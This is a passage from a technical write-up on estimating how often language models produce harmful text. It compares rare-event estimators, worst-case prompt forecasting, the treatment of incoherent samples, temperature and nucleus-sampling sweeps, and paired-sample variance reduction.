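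Two of the methods sampled promising prompts more often and reweighted them. Another split the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different prompts, turning $n$ runs into $n^2$ artificial ones. The reweighting methods were the most accurate, followed by recombination. A simple fit of a normal distribution was hardly better than guessing a constant.

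Wu and Hilton obtained that ranking after adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the unadjusted estimates on the same models. For the rarest tokens, the reweighting methods often found no example and returned zero, while recombination tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so a one-in-a-million event might become six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. It had less bias but more scatter between tokens. The best method depended on whether underestimates or overestimates counted as the worse error.

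Both studies cover only single tokens under greedy decoding, so they can't yet provide a base model's rate for harmful stories. They are more useful as a warning that an estimate of zero may only mean the search failed.

Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability of a behaviour among many prompts from the probabilities on a few. They convert each prompt's probability $r_i$ into a score

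$$\psi_i=-\log(-\log r_i)$$

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share of prompts at or above it on the other. Extending the line predicts the highest score in a larger set. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast sets of 10,000 to 90,000, with two Claude chat models and the base models behind them. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time.

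Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful text, which excludes every other wording. In a smaller test with 100 to 500 sampled answers per prompt from a chat model, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts depend on later prompts resembling the earlier ones, and because they are based on ten prompts, they can change with the choice of test set. They also apply to the worst prompt, so they don't replace an average continuation rate.

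### Incoherent samples

A reasonable objection to plain sampling is that base models often drift into nonsense, which a judge may misread. This happened in La Rosa's tests of chat models. On school mathematics problems, the grading program fell back on the last number in a text, so it usually recorded incoherent output as a wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions, similar output contained no answer to extract, so it went into a different category.

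The objection is a good reason to improve the judging, but truncated sampling would change the rate being measured. Incoherent text should be a separate class. Suppose plain samples are 12% harmful, 30% incoherent and 58% harmless, and nucleus samples are 16% harmful, 4% incoherent and 80% harmless. The harmful rate is four points higher with nucleus sampling, mostly because fewer of the samples are incoherent. Among coherent texts, the harmful share is about 17% in both cases.

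The share among coherent texts is a useful second figure, but it isn't the model's own rate. If the model's text becomes incoherent more often in violent scenes than in peaceful ones, excluding incoherent texts removes a disproportionate amount of violence. Where a judge can't tell whether broken text is harmful, the experimenter can give a range, here from 12% to 42%. Angell and colleagues handled two of their traits differently, counting an output only if it scored at least 50 out of 100 for both coherence and the trait, which groups incoherent text with good behaviour.

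The definition of incoherence needs to be checked by reading the texts. La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1, a chat model, label 152 texts with the source model and temperature hidden. Among the Llama-3.1-8B texts that reached the length limit, all those sampled at temperature 1.3 were degenerate, while all those sampled at 0.7 were coherent but unfinished. A text therefore shouldn't be classed as incoherent just because it reached the limit. Shorter continuations also help because they leave less room for drift, but the resulting rate applies only to that length.

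### Sweeping from plain to greedy

An experimenter can measure the decoder's contribution by generating text from the same prompts at several settings, for example temperatures 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and then greedy decoding. A second series can hold the temperature at 1 and lower $p$ from 1, which separates the effect of truncation from that of lower temperature. If an earlier study used temperature 0.7 with $p=0.9$, the experimenter should test that combination too. The rate at that setting minus the rate at temperature 1 and $p=1$ is the decoder's contribution to the published result.

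If the harmful rate rises toward the greedy end, harmful continuations are concentrated in the head of the distribution, and if it falls, they are more often in the tail. The harmful rate can also rise toward the greedy end just because fewer continuations are incoherent there, so the rates of all three classes should be reported at each setting. Mild and toxic prompts should have separate curves, because opposite shifts in the two groups can cancel out in an average.

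The start of the temperature curve can be calculated from the plain samples alone. Let $h_t$ be the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at step $t$, and let $\alpha=1/T$. Differentiating the decoder's probability for each text gives

$$\left.\frac{dR_C}{d\alpha}\right|_{\alpha=1}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\mathbf{1}[y\in C]\sum_t\big(\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+h_t\big)\right]$$

For the sixteen words, the slope is −0.30. Lowering the temperature to 0.9 raises $\alpha$ by 0.11, so the formula predicts a fall of about 3.4 points from 75%. The exact fall is 3.5 points. The estimate gets noisier with length, but it requires no extra generation if the experimenter saves the entropy with each token's log-probability.

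Differences between settings should be calculated prompt by prompt, because prompts that produce many harmful continuations at one setting often do so at another. If two settings' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, and random variation within each prompt is negligible, Miller's formula for paired scores implies that the variance of the difference would be half what it would be if the scores were treated as unrelated.

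Khanbayov and Kurban describe a closer way to pair plain and truncated samples. The experimenter draws a token by plain sampling, and if the truncated set contains it, both texts receive it. Otherwise the truncated text gets a fresh draw from its own set, and the two texts continue separately. Prompts on which the texts never separate contribute a difference of zero. In tests on mathematics and science questions, this method cut the variance by a factor of 1.2 to 3.8 compared with ordinary pairing by prompt. The gain should be largest for short continuations and mild truncation, since long texts nearly always separate.
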